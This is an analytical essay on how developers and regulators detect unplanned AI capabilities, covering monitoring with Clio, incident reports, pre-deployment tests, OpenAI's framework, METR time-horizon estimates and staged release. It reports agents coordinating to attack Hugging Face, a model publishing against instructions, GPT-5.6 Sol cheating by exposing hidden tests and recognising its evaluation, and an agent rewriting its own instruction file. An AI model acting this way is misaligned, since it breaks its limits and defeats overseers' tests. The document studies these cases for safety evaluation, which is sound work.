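In October 2024, Anthropic first released a model that could operate a computer desktop. The company recognised that it could not anticipate every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model was operating a desktop. Tamkin and colleagues write that the results helped to refine safety measures and led to action against some accounts, but they don't report any unexpected ability. Their most concrete discoveries concern surprising conduct by users rather than by the model. In one case, many accounts were requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a co-ordinated operation.

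Clio could miss an unplanned capability even when the model displays it. If the summary of each conversation records only what the user requested, Clio will group a program repair made by a surprising new method with thousands of ordinary repairs. A developer could instead have the summary record, for example, what the model did that the user had not requested.

Rare behaviour also tends to disappear from the results. The privacy-protecting version of Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. With that limit, a behaviour that occurred 30 times in a million conversations would not appear. Anthropic removes these limits for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts. But Clio may still put those 30 conversations into a larger group, and Tamkin and colleagues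 say that it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. Some customers' agreements also exclude their data from analysis, even for safety.

A developer could look for unplanned capabilities by finding groups of conversations in which the model succeeds more often than the ability scales of Zhou and colleagues predict. Tamkin and colleagues made a similar comparison for another purpose. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the results of Anthropic's existing safety filters. Groups where the two disagreed revealed errors in the filters, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example.

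### What incident reports include

When something goes wrong outside the company, other people may learn about it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that should have worked independently found one another and co-ordinated without being asked. This was certainly unexpected behaviour. It also revealed an unexpected capability if nobody had known that so many agents could organise themselves. Developers could test for that capability by giving a group of agents permission to co-operate.

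Outside investigators can be more independent than the developer, but they usually see only what the developer shows them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review would not have covered a skill the agents showed only in June.

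Incident reports also over-represent harmful behaviour. Useful or harmless skills can be just as unplanned, but nobody files incident reports about them. The model in the NanoGPT contest found a training method good enough for competitors to adopt, but OpenAI's safety post mentions the method only because the model published it against instructions.

### How long a developer would have to watch

The chance of catching a behaviour depends on how often it occurs and how reliably the monitor recognises it. Suppose it occurs in one run in a million and the monitor catches half of all cases. The developer would need to monitor about six million runs for a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. A large company may collect six million short conversations quickly, but collecting as many runs that last for days will take much longer.

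Watching more runs won't reveal a skill that the agent never uses. The delivery robot imagined earlier might first track a person when a customer wants to stalk someone. If the developer gives access to a small, varied group first, an unusual order is more likely to arrive while the developer can still intervene. Existing logs may also show that the robot regularly changes course before a pedestrian steps into its path. An engineer who notices this could suspect that the robot predicts where people will walk, and test whether it can follow them.

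## What an assessment before deployment can claim

To decide whether to release a model, leading AI companies list the capabilities that could cause great harm, set a threshold for each, and test whether the model reaches it. If it reaches none of them, they infer that the model is safe enough to release without special safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three such policies, all of which provide for tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Inferring safety from these tests can work well for listed capabilities, but unplanned capabilities are by definition not on the list.

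### From a low score to a claim of safety

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

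Every model the framework covers undergoes automated tests that measure stand-ins for the dangerous capabilities. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. If no score gets that high, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can order a closer study by experts.

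In the same document, OpenAI calls any single attempt at elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. That is the right way to read a low score, but it means that the score alone can't show that a capability is absent. The developer also needs to know how likely the test was to reveal the capability. If p is the chance, before testing, that the model has it, and d is the chance that the test would then reveal it, the chance that remains after a negative result is

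```
p(1 − d) / ( p(1 − d) + 1 − p )
```

If a model has a 20 per cent chance (p) of having a capability, a test that finds nothing lowers that chance by an amount that depends on d, the probability that the test would reveal the capability if it were present. When d is 70 per cent, the chance falls to 7 per cent. When the test is a vague search and d is 10 per cent, it falls only to 18 per cent. A test of something else leaves it at 20 per cent, however well the testers carried it out. Developers can estimate d for a listed capability by hiding a similar skill in a model and measuring how often testers find it, as with the password-locked models. For a capability nobody has thought of, they have no estimate of either p or d.

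### How a capability gets past the procedure

The list of capabilities that an assessment covers may omit an unplanned one. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also have been impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Nobody can apply these conditions to a capability they haven't imagined, and some capabilities that people have imagined don't meet them. OpenAI keeps five of those on a second list for further research: acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, replicating, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

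A test before deployment may fail to elicit a capability that the model has. OpenAI makes a serious effort to avoid this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available agent software. It may also add fine-tuning if it plans to release the model's weights. But the hide-and-seek agents' skill at building shelters did not appear even under fine-tuning. Writing about an earlier version of OpenAI's framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi argued that no team of testers can elicit everything that internet users will after release, so thresholds have to allow for the difference.

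The model may also change after the test, through more training, new tools or a memory that grows with use. In the hide-and-seek experiment, for example, the seekers learned to surf on boxes only late in training.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Even for listed capabilities, current models have outgrown some of the best tests. METR's main measure of an agent is its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the agent completes half the time. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the agent's results:

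```
chance of success  =  1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
```

where t is the length of the task, h the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To locate h, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, which for a strong agent means very long ones. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or more.

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

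| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Little evidence separates the estimates. Suppose that β is 1 and that all five of the longest tasks take exactly 16 hours. An agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete 2.1 of the five on average, one with 71 hours would complete 4.1, and one with 270 hours would complete 4.7. The average results for horizons of 71 and 270 hours therefore differ by less than one task. METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement.

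METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. Counting this as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure software engineering ability. But the model found a way to get information the testers had hidden, and someone looking for unplanned capabilities would want a record of each such success and the method used.

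METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. Those are fair grounds for judging general ability, but a trend gives little warning of an isolated new skill. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

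### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

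OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) declared that Astra had reached the threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it look for flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, with no prepared answers, and it found more there.

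The benchmark could show only that Astra had reached the top of the scale. The open search was much more informative, because the number of undiscovered flaws a model can find has no obvious limit. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI used a more specialised model, released in November 2026, to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

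The Astra case shows one advantage of listing capabilities in advance. OpenAI had defined the threshold more than a year earlier, and it acted before it had proof that the model had crossed it. But a "cannot rule out" standard only works for capabilities on a list. No developer can rule out every capability that nobody has imagined, so applying the standard to those would block every release.

Defining the Critical threshold was easier than deciding how to respond to it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was making that update, with Astra already close to the threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's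 development and continued others under stricter controls. It judged its safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released Astra two days later, alongside its *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026).

### What the rules require for capabilities not on the list

OpenAI's framework has several provisions for unexpected capabilities. The company reviews its categories periodically and when it learns something significant. Staff must report any noteworthy observations that affect how to interpret the test results, and the advisory group can commission any further study it wants. These provisions let OpenAI respond once somebody has noticed a new capability, but the tests are designed to check for the listed thresholds, and nobody has a standing duty to search for other capabilities.

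The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says that independent experts prepared it and that its safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter indicates how the EU expects developers to test their models against "a range of foreseeable harms". These are again harms that somebody can list in advance. But the Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. A duty to search suits unplanned capabilities better than a longer list does, but it is harder to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a developer ran a named test but can't easily check whether it searched hard enough.

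Rules also differ in when they apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under EU and Californian law, applies its assessments to released models and, in some cases, to internal use, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. If a capability that poses a different kind of risk first appeared in internal use, these assessments might not cover it until the model's release.

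*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to state why the model won't cause unacceptable harm in that context, rather than report that it failed certain tests, and each step of the argument is open to challenge.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only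 this training, not internal or external deployment.

In the guidelines, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from the current training run to attack its own test environments, so that gaps can be found and closed. This could catch unplanned capabilities, because a checkpoint can use any skill it has acquired by then, including those nobody listed, and testers don't have to guess how it might get out of the environment.

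### Testing more often and leaving a margin

A developer who tests at intervals during training can find a new capability before the model reaches users. The first version of OpenAI's framework, in 2023, called for tests at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled. Under the 2025 version, the company selects a checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. This saves effort, but forecasts are least reliable for capabilities that nobody planned.

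Testing only when the number of training episodes doubles leaves long gaps late in training. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers began box surfing after about 380 million episodes, and the hiders began defending against it at about 458 million. If the team had tested at 25 million episodes and then at every doubling, they would have found box surfing at 400 million, provided that somebody was watching for new strategies, but they would not have examined the defence until 800 million.

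Small training runs can also serve as an early warning. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. It resumed the large run on 28 August. The precaution is sensible, but smaller runs may not show what the large one will produce. In the simplest version of hide-and-seek, only two of the six strategies ever appeared.

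Outside testers who see only the finished model can't do any of this. METR points out that future models might misbehave less in tests because they have learned to evade detection, and that testers can't tell whether this is the case without deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce a secure place to work inside the company.

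A safety margin is a lower threshold that triggers action early. It has to cover both what the testers failed to draw out and what the model will gain before the next test:

```
warning level  =  threshold / (elicitation gap × growth until the next test)
```

If the danger begins at a time horizon of 100 hours, users eventually get twice as much out of a model as testers do, and the horizon doubles between tests, the developer should act at 100 / (2 × 2) = 25 hours. This safety margin takes little effort to apply, and it works for abilities that grow steadily. But when measurements are as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, a factor of four is too small to help much, because the interval under the standard method already spans a factor of eight. A margin also gives no protection against a skill that appears all at once or one that has no threshold.

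### Releasing in stages and limiting access

If tests can't cover everything, a developer can give the model to a few people first and watch what happens. The best argument for this is the early internal use of the long-running model, which OpenAI concluded "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. The company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, in October.

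The drawback of staging is that the developer learns of a dangerous capability only when the model uses it. That may be acceptable when the model makes a misplaced submission to a public contest, but not when it attacks a hospital. Staging also works only if the developer can withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded its weights, they can keep running it and fine-tune it to bring out latent skills.

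A developer can rely on limits on access without knowing everything the model can do. An agent without a network connection can't attack a distant computer, whether or not anyone has tested its hacking. One argument OpenAI says it may use for a model that has crossed a threshold is that the model lacks the permissions or means to cause the harm. With such limits, the developer has to rule out far fewer capabilities, mainly those that would let the model or its users get past the limits.

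How much a limit protects depends on its type. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, and when OpenAI tested attempts to bypass this training, the model refused 91.5 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But this training does little about a skill in another field. Cutting off the network limits the use of both known and unknown skills, but it also removes much of what makes an agent useful. Monitoring every action gives a level of protection between the two. It lets useful work continue but may miss unfamiliar kinds of harmful action, and according to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing.

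### Assessing again after a change

Sheth and colleagues warn that a safety certificate can lapse, and their warning already applies to agents in use. Their examples come from OpenClaw, a widely used agent program. One agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. The program's public collection of add-ons reportedly grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of its launch. An agent's capabilities can therefore grow after an assessment without further training of the underlying model.

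Sheth and colleagues overstate the contrast between open-ended systems and ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting what the agent will do. The reward in hide-and-seek never changed, and the agents still surprised the team hundreds of millions of episodes into the run. Ordinary training needs repeated assessment too, though probably less often. Sheth and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect milder forms of the same problems in systems that adapt only a little.

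They recommend continuous evaluation, with tests that become harder as the system improves and attacks on the whole evolving process rather than on one frozen model. They also propose limiting how much a system may change from one step to the next. This would give reviewers time to keep up, but somebody has to decide how to measure change. A limit on lines of altered code might still allow a one-line edit that gives the agent network access.

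OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment after some changes, such as allowing users to fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding significant features. It also requires one after a minor update that brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. This last rule is circular for unplanned capabilities, because somebody has to notice the increase before the rule applies. A fixed trigger, such as any new tool or any further training, would avoid this problem but would lead to many assessments that find nothing.

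What is being assessed can change quickly, as the change log of Astra's system card shows. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. Dots may well be built on existing capabilities, as OpenAI says, but an assessment of short sessions doesn't automatically apply to them, because an agent that runs continuously can succeed through persistence.

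### Claims of different strength

With these methods a developer can support some claims well before deployment and others not at all.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model can do this task | One success that testers have checked for cheating |
| It fails at this task with these tools and this much effort | Repeated failures, by testers who did find a similar skill hidden in another model |
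| New behaviour is rare in this kind of use | A large random sample of runs and a Good–Turing estimate |
| It can't cause this harm in this deployment | Limits on access that current checkpoints and human attackers have failed to get past |
| It has no dangerous unplanned capabilities | No existing method |

All the supported claims except the first hold only for a stated checkpoint, set of tools and type of use, so a careful assessment would name the changes that would invalidate it.

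### How far lessons from game worlds apply to language models

Much of the evidence on unplanned capabilities comes from agents in small simulated worlds. Some of its lessons follow from logic and apply to any agent. For example, repeated failures at a task don't prove that an agent is unable to do it. Other lessons depend on what the agent learned from, how people give it goals and what tools it has.

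Unlike the XLand agent, a language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its developers can't trace all its abilities to the tasks in its later training. But people have already described and named most of what is in that writing, so a list of human professions and crimes is a reasonable first guess at what the model might do, whereas nobody had a name for box surfing before agents did it. The list will become less useful if long reinforcement learning takes models beyond what people have written about.

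Goals are easier to search in XLand, because each one is a formula that software can generate and check. Requests to a language model have no such structure, and many answers need a judge, but a tester can ask for a new skill in plain words. The contrast between the password-locked models and the hide-and-seek agents suggests that fine-tuning also brings out skills more easily in language models. If natural latent skills in language models behave like those planted in the password-locked models, which nobody has shown, a failure after fine-tuning is better evidence of inability in a language model than in a game-playing agent.

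A language model that can run programs is harder to assess than an XLand agent because it may use any software it can reach, including software written after the assessment. An XLand agent can act only inside the simulator, so a developer who tests it there has tested it in the only environment where it can act. Long tasks also cost more to repeat, so a tournament like the one between XLand checkpoints would be very expensive if each run lasted for days.

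Language models can also recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Ofria's digital organisms had evolved to respond to test inputs without understanding them, but a model that can reason about who is testing it may detect a test it has never encountered. Testers can read a language model's written reasoning, which they could not do with the game agents, and METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's. To its credit, OpenAI avoids training against this reasoning, because doing so could teach a model to conceal its intentions.
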